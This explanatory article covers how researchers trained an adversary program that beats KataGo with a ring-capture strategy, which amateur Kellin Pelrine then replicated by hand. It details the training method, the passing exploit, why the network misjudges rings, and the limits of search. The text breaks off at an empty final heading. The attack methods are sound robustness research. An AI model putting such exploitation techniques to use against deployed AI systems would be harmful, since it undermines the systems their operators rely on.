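# How an amateur beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy found by another program

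## Go, the programs and the games in question

In the winter of 2022–23 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur at the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, at the time the strongest program open to challengers on the online Go server KGS. He played without computer help, but had prepared by studying the game records of a second program, an *adversary*. Researchers from FAR AI, MIT and UC Berkeley had trained it solely to beat KataGo, the Go program on which JBXKata005 is based. The adversary lures its opponent into linking stones in a ring around a few of the adversary's own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Pelrine used the same strategy. The revised version of the group's paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), reports his games.

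### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19 by 19 grid cross. Black plays first. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines, not diagonally, are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

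Whether a group can survive depends on the empty points it encloses. If White has completely surrounded a black group with one empty point inside it, that point is the group's last liberty, and White can capture the whole group by playing there. If the group has two separate empty points inside, called eyes, White cannot capture it. A white stone in either eye would have no liberty of its own and would capture nothing, because the other eye still gives the black group a liberty. Depending on the rule set, the move is illegal or White loses the stone. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can make them whatever the opponent does, and dead if it can neither make them nor break out, even while its stones are still on the board. In some stand-offs, groups survive without eyes. When two neighbouring enemy groups both lack two eyes,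 they usually race to capture each other, and the number of liberties decides which side captures first.

A ring of stones, or *cyclic group*, dies like any other group if it doesn't have two eyes and the opponent surrounds it from the outside without losing their stones in the middle.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules common in computer Go, which gives each side a point for every stone it has on the board and for every empty point in a region bordered only by its own stones. White also gets komi, a fixed bonus that makes up for Black's first move. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points. The half point rules out draws, and if every point on the board belongs to one side or the other, Black needs 184 of the 361 to win.

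Two human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Games played by programs need automatic scoring, which removes only stones that an algorithm can prove are dead. This difference matters for the first weakness the researchers found in KataGo, but hardly at all for the ring.

Players of unequal strength can even out a game with handicap stones, which Black puts on the board before White's first move. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviews in *Go Lives*, values a two-stone handicap at about 18 points. That is a large advantage, since good players often finish within a few points of each other. The usual maximum is nine stones, and Wang and colleagues judge that a professional who received nine would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

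Amateur Go players start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move to the dan ranks, which count up from 1. Professionals have a separate series of dan ranks. A gap of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone. The scales differ from place to place. The club-level player who wrote the essay *Go, Baduk, Weiqi* is 2 kyu in the European federation, 1 kyu in the American association, 1 dan on the KGS server and 4 dan on the Chinese server Fox. On KGS, the old open-source program GnuGo is ranked 10 or 11 kyu, and JBXKata005 was ranked 9 dan, the top of that server's scale.

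### How a Go program chooses a move

Current programs combine a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move, which reflects how promising the move looks (the *policy*), and an estimate of the chance of winning (the *value*). In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the group's plain-language account, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) compare the network to a player's intuition and the search to the player working out what would happen next.

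The search, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current board and walks down the tree, choosing a move at each step, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, the search adds it to the tree, and the new estimate feeds into the averages of all the positions on the way there. Then the next walk begins. At a position $x$ where the program itself is to move, the search steps to the follow-up position $c$ with the highest value of

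$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \cdot \pi(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has examined from $c$ onwards, $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move, and $S$ is the number of positions examined so far at and beyond a given point. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term sends the search back to moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high $\pi(c)$ but have been examined little so far, and it shrinks as $S(c)$ grows. Where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, looking for the reply that is worst for the program. When the walks are over, the program picks its move at random, giving a higher probability to candidates with more examined positions behind them, so in practice it mostly plays the one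 that the search examined most.

The number of positions that a program examines in this way before a move is its number of *visits*, the usual measure of how much it searches. With one visit, the program doesn't search and plays directly from the network's initial output. As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 1, and suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and the search keeps rating it at 0.95. A second move has a probability of 0.01 and a provisional rating of 0.75. (An unexamined move starts with a rating somewhat below that of the position it comes from.) The search then first examines the second move after about 500 visits. A program that stops at 100 never examines it, even if it is the only move that works.

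More visits make a program stronger, but with diminishing returns. When Wang and colleagues compared KataGo networks of different ages, each doubling of visits improved playing strength by about the same amount. Computing time grows faster than strength, and at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

A program like KataGo learns by playing against itself, a method known as *self-play*, so it needs no supply of good moves to copy. It starts from a network with random settings. Training then moves the network's policy closer to the choices made by the search, and its value closer to the actual results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better choices to imitate. Gleave and colleagues point to another advantage of self-play: the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises with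 the learner's skill. The version of KataGo that the group attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games. KataGo's training varies the komi and the details of the rules from game to game, but the positions in those games are mostly the ones that the program's own style of play leads to.

After watching KataGo play the world's best professional in 2026, Morse told Lantz that he thought the human had calculated better, but that the program was far better at judging whole positions. It could tell which of two quite different continuations was really better when each appeared to win by seven or eight points. This is one teacher's reading of three games, but if he is right, the strength of these programs lies mainly in the network's evaluation, and the search has to find and correct any mistakes in that evaluation on its own.

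### KataGo, Leela Zero and the best human players

David Wu, who posts in Go forums as lightvector, published KataGo in 2019. It is open source, and volunteers donate computing time to its training, which was still going on in 2026. KataGo estimates both the chance of winning and the margin in points, which Morse explains is how human players think about a game. The points estimate made KataGo more useful for study than its predecessors, and many professionals now practise with it. KataGo's network also predicts which side will end up owning each point on the board. These ownership predictions speed up training and do not directly affect the choice of a move, but people can use them to check whether the network evaluates a particular group as alive.

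Leela Zero is an older open-source program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, with a separately trained network. Its final version dates from February 2021. An early version of Wu's KataGo beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, a third program of the same type that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. At the time of the study, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program.

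Programs had overtaken the best humans some years before. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo's network without search at the level of a weak professional, and estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at around 128 visits per move. The estimate is indirect because it relies on a chain of matches between programs. Still, Pelrine's games against KataGo and Leela Zero included some at 100,000 visits per move, nearly 800 times that threshold.

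A three-game match in July 2026 gives a more direct comparison. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received two handicap stones and more time to think than KataGo because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Morse found that margin astonishing, although he also thought the organisers had left KataGo's special settings for handicap games partly switched off. At the same handicap, the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals. Shin needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo in a match, whereas Pelrine even won a game in which he gave JBXKata005 a start of nine stones.

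### Who Pelrine is, and when he played

Most readers learned of the games from the press, which did not make clear which program Pelrine had played. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that he won 14 of 15 games against "the KataGo system". A player who opened the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) on the forum Life In 19x19 with a link to the Financial Times had to ask which program it was. The research group's own page of game records, FAR AI's *Human games*, shows that all fifteen games were against JBXKata005, which somebody outside the group had set up on KGS with a customised KataGo. The games against the standard KataGo and against Leela Zero were separate.

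Some accounts describe Pelrine as an amateur and others as an expert, and both are accurate. He is not a professional player, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* describes him as "ranked 2nd among American amateurs", which looks like a misunderstanding of that ranking. The paper calls him a Go expert, and he was one compared with his co-authors. Tony Wang, its first author, is a novice.

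Pelrine was also one of the researchers, which matters more for judging the result. The paper's list of contributions credits him with analysing the adversary's strategy and with reproducing the attack by hand against several programs. A later podcast, AI Stories' *How He Crushed a Superhuman Go-Playing AI 14 Games to 1*, introduces him as a research scientist at FAR AI and a doctoral researcher at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. Engadget credits FAR AI with making the victory possible but does not mention that the winner was a co-author of the study. He had already studied the adversary's games when he sat down to play, and he had a good idea of where the program would go wrong.

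The published record runs as follows.

- In November 2022 the group released the first version of its paper. The adversary in it beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early, and the ring does not yet appear. Pelrine is not among the ten authors.
- In early 2023 a revision followed, with "Superhuman" in place of "Professional-Level" in the title. It added the attack on the ring, Pelrine's games, and Pelrine as an author.
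- In mid-February 2023 the Financial Times reported the 14 wins. Choi dates the report to 18 February, the day on which the forum thread began.
- In July 2023 the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the group published its plain-language account on the 14th.

That account says that Pelrine defeated KataGo "in 2022", while all the press coverage dates from 2023. The two are consistent if he started playing soon after the first version of the paper came out. He needed to learn from the adversary's games with the ring, and that version has none, so November 2022 is the likely earliest date. A post from 18 February in the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread mentions another amateur, a 5-kyu player, who had reported success with the same weakness two months before. The 15 games were played by 18 February at the latest, because the thread's opening post already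 gives the score and links to the page with the game records, where FAR AI lists the games without dates. His first win over KataGo therefore most likely came in the last weeks of 2022, and the run of 15 on KGS either then or in the first weeks of 2023.

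## How a second program found the strategy

The researchers got the idea of searching for a flaw in KataGo from a board position that one of them, Michael Dennis, had built. KataGo handled it badly, though it would hardly come up in a real game. The conference version of the group's paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), shows a position of this kind. Black can always win it by connecting two black groups whenever White plays between them. Yet when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that KataGo struggles because the task is long and a single slip loses the game.

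Such a position doesn't help anyone beat KataGo, because KataGo's own moves would first have to help create it. The researchers therefore trained a program to start from an empty board, play only legal moves and still steer KataGo into a serious mistake.

### What the adversary could see

The adversary could submit any board position to a frozen copy of KataGo's network and receive the network's output. It had no access to the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the output. An attacker with the weights can calculate how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction, but the adversary had to find KataGo's mistakes by playing.

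The group imposed this restriction on itself, although KataGo's weights are public. The restriction makes the method more widely usable, because anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, free or commercial, can query it this way. Freezing the copy also matches normal use, because a released program doesn't learn from the people who play it.

The group chose KataGo because it expected the program to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so every program must have some weak spots. But self-play tends to remove the ones that are easy to find, because if a simple trick beats the program, it will probably run into that trick while playing itself and learn to counter it.

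The researchers also had to rule out the trivial way to beat KataGo, which is to train a copy of it for longer or let the copy search more. They therefore tracked how much computing the adversary used, and they looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. That pattern suggests that the adversary exploits a specific weakness and is not simply better at Go.

### Training against a frozen copy

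The adversary plays complete games against the frozen copy and learns from the results. The researchers call this *victim-play*. The adversary trains only on positions where it is to move. The researchers left out KataGo's turns because including them would also have taught the network to imitate KataGo, and they wanted it to exploit KataGo instead.

The group also had to change the search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary faces a very different player, so the group modified Monte Carlo tree search and named the result Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. On its own turns in the search tree, the adversary picks the next step by the same formula as KataGo. On the target's turns, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities that KataGo's network gives for that position. The averages and counts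 in the formula include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, the kind of position its network has trained on.

Suppose, for example, that a plan wins against every reply except one defensive move, and that KataGo's network gives this move a probability of 2 percent. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's strongest reply, so it finds the defence and drops the plan. A-MCTS encounters the defence in only about one of fifty tries, so it still gives the plan about a 98 percent chance of winning.

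This version of A-MCTS treats KataGo as a player that doesn't search. When KataGo does search, it may find the defence. A more exact version runs KataGo's own search at each of its turns in the tree, but that multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers used the simpler version for training and most of their tests. The adversary lost some games as a result. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, and in five of the nine it had a winning position before it let the ring escape. When the researchers reran those five positions with the more exact version, the adversary found the right move in all of them. In two cases, simulating ten visits of KataGo's search was enough.

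The adversary's network began with random settings because of the ban on using KataGo's weights. A random start also left more room for strange strategies, whereas a copy of KataGo might simply have become a stronger Go player. But a random network loses practically every game against a strong opponent, so it has few wins to learn from. Using KataGo's training software helped, because it also trains the network on side tasks such as the ownership predictions, for which lost games are as useful as won ones.

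The other part of the remedy was a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of its network saved throughout training. The adversary that eventually found the ring started against a very early checkpoint and moved on to the next whenever it won more than half of its games. It worked through eleven checkpoints this way, all playing without search. The researchers turned on KataGo's search only after the adversary could beat the last checkpoint, starting at 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games to advance. Starting without search also reduced the computation needed for the early stages, since each game takes more computation as the target's visits increase.

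A team at DeepMind developed a similar method at about the same time and tried it on a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose design KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the team's adversary won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent against AlphaZero with 800 visits. It is unclear whether AlphaZero is stronger than the best humans at 800 visits, but the attack on KataGo worked at levels of search where KataGo clearly is.

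### The passing trick

The first full training run used six checkpoints, all without search. It produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, when KataGo played without search.

According to Gleave and colleagues, the adversary wins by securing one corner and letting KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It places a few stones in KataGo's area, where any human would regard them as dead, and then passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, also passes, which ends the game. The adversary's stones could still live if KataGo never responded to them, so the automatic scoring leaves them on the board. The empty points around them border on both colours, so KataGo loses most of its territory, while the adversary keeps its corner.

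In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the other three. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5 percent, and its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that human amateurs easily beat this adversary. Some Go players doubted that the trick was a real exploit, since KataGo would have won these games under human scoring. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these computer rules more often than under any others, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, including one that encourages early passing. Gleave and colleagues add that nothing about how humans play is built into KataGo, so the trick fails under human rules largely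 by luck.

Under the rules in force, KataGo did make a serious mistake, but a little search mostly prevented it. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15 percent of its games to the standard version of the adversary, and with 32 or more the attack stopped working. Even a script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of komi.

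The group then added a rule to KataGo's code that lets the program pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it would keep even if it passed on every turn. The patched program won all 1,000 test games against the pass adversary, which confirmed that passing had caused the defeats. Without search, it won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, so the patch hardly affected its ordinary play.

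The patch created a new weakness. In some stand-offs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched program isn't allowed to pass in these positions, so it has to play the losing move. The researchers discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random settings. This adversary learned to set up such stand-offs and consistently beat the patched program, but it lost to the original. A win against the patched program therefore didn't prove that KataGo itself had a flaw, and the group had to test later adversaries against both versions.

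### The ring

The researchers ran the search again from random settings against the patched program. They explain on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the patch was meant to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack. The search found the cyclic attack. None of the researchers had known that Go programs had trouble with rings until the adversary began to win with them.

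The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in all the following matches.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

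At 4,096 visits, the adversary did slightly better against the original program than against the patched one, so its wins didn't depend on a side effect of the patch. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, over 16,000 times as many as the adversary used. That result comes from only 50 games, so KataGo's true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58 and 84 percent. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers also split KataGo's search into 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a program somewhat weaker than the same number of visits in a single thread. More search stopped helping the adversary somewhere between 128 and 600 visits.

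In the sample games on the website, the adversary usually wins by more than 100 points, but one of its losses to KataGo at 10 million visits was by 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so if the capture fails, it scores almost nothing.

### What the training cost

The pass adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train and the cyclic adversary took 2,223, where one GPU-day is the work that a V100, an Nvidia processor for data centres, does in a day. Most of the difference comes from the target's search. The cyclic adversary needed about a million games, less than 2 percent of the number KataGo had played in its own training, but many of them were against an opponent that examined thousands of positions before each move.

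Much of that compute brought only small improvements. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about 750 GPU-days, won 65 percent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days it won 94 percent. The last thousand GPU-days, during which the target searched most deeply, raised this to 95.7 percent. Gleave and colleagues sometimes put the adversary's training compute at 8 percent of KataGo's, which is the figure for the version that won 94 percent, and sometimes at 14 percent, which is the figure for the final version.

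The group's follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), estimates that training the finished adversary took 10 percent as much compute as training KataGo, which differs from the earlier figures. It uses the same 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary but a different estimate for KataGo. Much of KataGo's training took place on volunteers' computers, so its total compute has to be inferred from an earlier stage on private hardware, which took 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion rows of training data. By the time of the attack, KataGo's training had produced 2.90 billion rows in total.

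Wang and colleagues assumed that the volunteers' rows took as much compute as the average row from the private stage, about 5.5 GPU-days per million. This gave a total of 15,881 GPU-days, and 2,223 is 14 percent of that. They described the total as a lower bound, because the private stage had begun with small networks that needed less compute and had used less search. Tseng and colleagues corrected for both by taking the rate from the later part of the private stage, when the networks were large, and adding a quarter for the deeper search, which comes to about 9 GPU-days per million rows. Their total is 21,681 GPU-days, and 2,223 is 10 percent of that. The second estimate is still rough, but it includes compute that the first left out, so 10 percent is the better figure.

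The adversary's network is also much smaller than the KataGo network it beat. Tseng and colleagues count about 1 million parameters in a network of the adversary's size, compared with 47 million in that KataGo network.

### A poor player

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. FAR AI also lists two wins for him against the pass adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points, which means he took nearly the whole board.

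One author's two games are weak evidence on their own, but the group also put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked at around 17 kyu, which is novice level and well below the old program GnuGo.

One reason to be careful with these results is that the adversary's search predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network in all these games, even though it was playing a different opponent. But the adversary had learned little about Go beyond how to beat one particular opponent, and the researchers doubt that correct predictions would have helped much, because their adversaries often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

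### How the attack changed during training

To see how the strategy developed, a Go expert on the team reviewed games from about ten points in the adversary's training. For each point, he reviewed five games against each of four opponents: an early KataGo checkpoint, a middle one, and the final network with and without search.

At first the adversary won mainly against the early checkpoint. It captured groups that the checkpoint had misjudged, but the expert could not find a consistent strategy that a human would understand. The checkpoint seemed to miscount liberties in many kinds of positions.

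After about 220 million training steps (small adjustments to the network), the adversary began to lure KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. It also set up many kos, places where the two sides can take turns capturing a single stone. KataGo often made the decisive mistake by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group. The adversary then captured everything. Sometimes the large group formed a ring, but more often it didn't.

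This attack beat the middle checkpoint and the final network when it played without search. The adversary did worse against the early checkpoint, which was much weaker. The expert attributes this to the early checkpoint's habit of playing many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do. The checkpoint captured the loose stones whether or not it needed to, which happened to save its large group.

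The ring became the adversary's main strategy at about 270 million steps, but for a long time it worked only against opponents that didn't search. The expert attributed this to timing. In the early ring attacks, KataGo could often still escape until a move or two before the capture, so searching a few moves ahead would reveal the danger in time. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves between the last chance to escape and the capture. Towards 500 million steps, the adversary began to produce rings with longer gaps, and its results against searching opponents improved sharply. The gap continued to grow with the strength of the target, averaging 6.4 moves in a sample of 25 wins against KataGo with relatively little search and 8.4 moves in 25 wins against it at 10 million visits.

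The training did not reward strategies that people could understand, but the curriculum may have favoured them indirectly. A trap that depends on a particular arrangement of stones and springs on the next move is of little use against an opponent that searches. A large structure that KataGo misjudges over many moves and in many arrangements still works against such an opponent, and is much easier for a person to recognise.

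### Why nobody had found it before

As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of KataGo's many users had exploited either flaw before. They hadn't exploited the passing trick because it doesn't work under human scoring. Gleave and colleagues think players would have found it long ago if it did.

The ring works under human rules, but it rarely comes up. KataGo's developer David Wu, commenting under the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, estimates without a count that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Among top professionals, he says, a notable case appears only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. This rarity fits with the history of other flaws in Go programs, which people noticed in more common situations. Early programs misread ladders, a basic tactic in which one side chases a group diagonally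 across the board, and played certain complicated openings badly. These situations come up often enough for people to notice the mistakes, and Wu fixed them in KataGo by hand.

No one had produced a ring on purpose, partly because rings were rare and partly because a person who tried would have had to start by playing badly. In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10, and it stayed far ahead until the trap closed some 180 moves later. A human experimenting with such moves would have appeared to be losing and had little reason to continue. The adversary played a million games, and its training reinforced whatever won, however bad the moves looked.

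## Why the Go programs misjudge a ring of stones

The cyclic attack takes well over a hundred moves, and for most of that time the target program could easily stop it. It doesn't, because its network wrongly rates the ring of stones under attack as safe. A person who copies the attack can therefore surround the ring slowly while the program plays elsewhere.

### Confident until the last moves

Wang and colleagues compared the winning chances that KataGo and the adversary calculated at each turn. KataGo typically put its own chances above 99 percent for most of the game. Its estimate then dropped sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games the estimate rose and fell sharply before that, for example during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 of a randomly chosen game. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

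A Go expert on the team analysed one game in detail. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to do so. Until move 189, KataGo had simple ways to save the ring and win by a huge margin. The expert thought even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found them.

Pelrine's opponents reacted just as late. In one game against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, although it still had several liberties. The program resigned at move 237, after he had captured the ring. According to the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, which explains how to carry out the attack, the program meanwhile plays the small, slightly slack moves of a player who is far ahead. Now and then it makes a threat that needs an answer, but the human can ignore many of its moves.

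Even when the ring survives, KataGo may not have recognised the danger. The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke through the stones around the ring or connected it to another group. Most of these moves could equally have been routine moves to finish off a won game.

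### Changing a single stone

These positions are unusual in several ways, so the researchers had to check that the ring itself was causing the error. They prepared pairs of almost identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without, and had the network evaluate them without search.

One pair of boards came from a real game between one of the researchers and KataGo. The boards differ in the colour of a single stone, which breaks the ring but changes the score by at most one point. Every group keeps its liberties and its status as alive or dead, and the best next moves stay the same. The stones of the ring are doomed on both boards. Yet many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two boards very differently. The same happened in an artificial position where the researchers swapped the colours of two stones. A few of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network reacted strongly to a change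 that broke the ring, but not to a change made when the ring was already broken.

A ring with one stone missing probably has the same effect, as long as the program can still add the stone. The adversary won some of its games with rings like this.

David Wu reported a similar test in his comment under the essay. He edited positions so that the stones around the inner group still enclosed it but no longer formed a loop, and the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group. Wu was replying to the essay's author, who doubted that rings fully explained the misjudgement because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu took this as evidence that the ring was the cause, since KataGo handles inside liberties correctly when there is no large ring.

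### Counting the same liberties again

Wu's explanation starts with the design of KataGo's convolutional network, a stack of layers in which the values at each point of the board depend on the values at that point and its immediate neighbours in the layer before. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

A network like this could learn to count a group's liberties by passing subtotals along the stones. If a stone's eastern neighbour reports three liberties and the stone has one of its own, it reports four to its western neighbour. To put this in symbols, suppose that each liberty touches only one stone of the group, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. The message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is then

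$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group that touch $i$. Each stone adds its own liberties to all the messages it receives, and the result is its count for the whole group.

In a group that branches but never closes into a loop, there is only one route between any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once and the count is right. In a ring, the messages keep travelling round, passing the stone where they started and picking up the same liberties again.

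In a hypothetical ring of 24 stones with six liberties left, messages travelling in both directions go round once in 24 steps. A stone with no liberty of its own then has a count of 12, because each liberty has been counted once from each direction. After 48 steps, the count is 24. If the group around the ring has eight liberties, the ring will lose the race to capture, but a count of 12 makes it appear to be winning.

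The real network doesn't necessarily follow this formula, but Wu argues that training could easily arrive at a similar method and keep it. To handle rings correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring it had already counted. That would use more of its capacity, and large rings are too rare in self-play to justify that. The network can handle small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers are enough to cover them and they appear all the time.

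Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples was the main reason for the error. The evidence is stronger for the lack of examples than for the role of the convolutional network. When he wrote the comment, KataGo's training had been starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings for about two months. The network's evaluations of many such positions had already changed dramatically. This doesn't show that the network had been counting liberties twice, since extra examples would probably help with other kinds of error too.

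*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by Ju, Wu (not KataGo's author) and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, bears on the role of the convolutional network. It compared two small networks trained on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional. In the other, three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, which let every point on the board draw on information from every other point at once. Each network then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70 percent of games against the convolutional network and in 24 percent against the mixed one.

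Passing information only between neighbours therefore seems to contribute to the error. But the adversary had trained against KataGo, not either of these networks, so one trained against the mixed network might do much better. The error also occurs without a convolutional network. A program that Tseng and colleagues built entirely on a transformer has the same flaw, and misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board. They suspect that self-play, or deep learning in general, causes the error. Self-play can't be the only cause, because the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games and still did badly. All these networks were probably trained on very few large rings.

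KataGo doesn't quite fit the simplest version of Wu's account. Its network receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine as part of its input, so if Wu is right, the network's own faulty estimate must be overriding them. Wu explains in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he also gave the network a way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer. That helps it take account of distant fights and who is ahead, but evidently not enough to evaluate rings correctly.

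In the same interview, Wu says that people are "not entirely sure" why networks make this mistake. He also mentions another rule of thumb that fails on rings. An eye is false if the opponent can destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it, which is roughly the case when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group forms a loop and has two eyes that look false by this rule but keep it alive. Mistaking this living group for a dead one can't be the error behind the cyclic attack, which depends on a dead group looking alive, but it shows that rules for ordinary groups can fail on rings in more than one way. Wu says the two-headed dragon also confuses people at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

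### Why searching further helps only partly

Search is supposed to correct the network's mistakes, but it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Suppose KataGo has one last chance to save its ring. The network gives it a 99 percent chance of winning whether it plays the saving move or an ordinary move elsewhere. To tell the two moves apart, the search has to explore what follows the ordinary move until the ring is captured, or until the capture is so close that the network recognises the danger.

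The search looks for the opponent's most damaging replies, but the network rates the moves that gradually surround the ring as harmless, so the search rarely visits them. When it does reach a capture, the bad result initially has little effect on the average. If 999 positions have a value of 0.99 and one has a value of 0, the average is still 0.989. The search has to return to the losing line many times before the estimate falls noticeably.

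The difficulty therefore depends on *moves-to-capture*, the researchers' term for the number of moves between the target's last chance to win and the capture. They assume the adversary captures as fast as possible, but include any delaying moves the target actually made. If there were just five plausible moves at every turn, a gap of three moves would allow 125 sequences, a gap of six 15,625 and a gap of eight 390,625. A real search doesn't try all sequences equally, but the number that could contain the capture still grows exponentially with the gap.

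This fits the rise in the average gap in the adversary's wins, from about six moves to about eight when KataGo used 10 million visits. The gap was only three moves in six of the 25 lower-search games, but it was at least five in all 25 games at 10 million visits.

KataGo's results against the adversary improve with more visits, but this may be because it forms fewer rings rather than because it evaluates them better. To find out, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo fixed positions in which the ring was already in danger. The expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move, each at the last point where it could still have won. The researchers then increased the visits and checked whether the search ranked a winning move first. They did the same with the six positions that had a gap of three moves.

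| Visits | Winning move found, ten chosen positions | Winning move found, six positions with a three-move gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search helps. At 100,000 visits, the setting at which Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, KataGo found a winning move in only half of the ten positions. At 500,000 visits, its top move still lost in one of the ten and settled nothing in another. KataGo needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits to solve the last of the six positions.

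The researchers then took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. They gave it a billion visits, and it chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. At 10 million visits an hour, a single move would take more than four days.

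This result is compatible with eight out of ten at 500,000 visits because the positions came from different opponents. The ten came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, trained only against targets with up to 256 visits, and the five came from games against the finished version, trained against much deeper search. The five were also selected from games that KataGo had lost even with a million visits, so they don't show how often a billion visits would fail in general. They do show that a program would miss some rings with any search it could realistically run during a game.

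## How a person learned the strategy and played it

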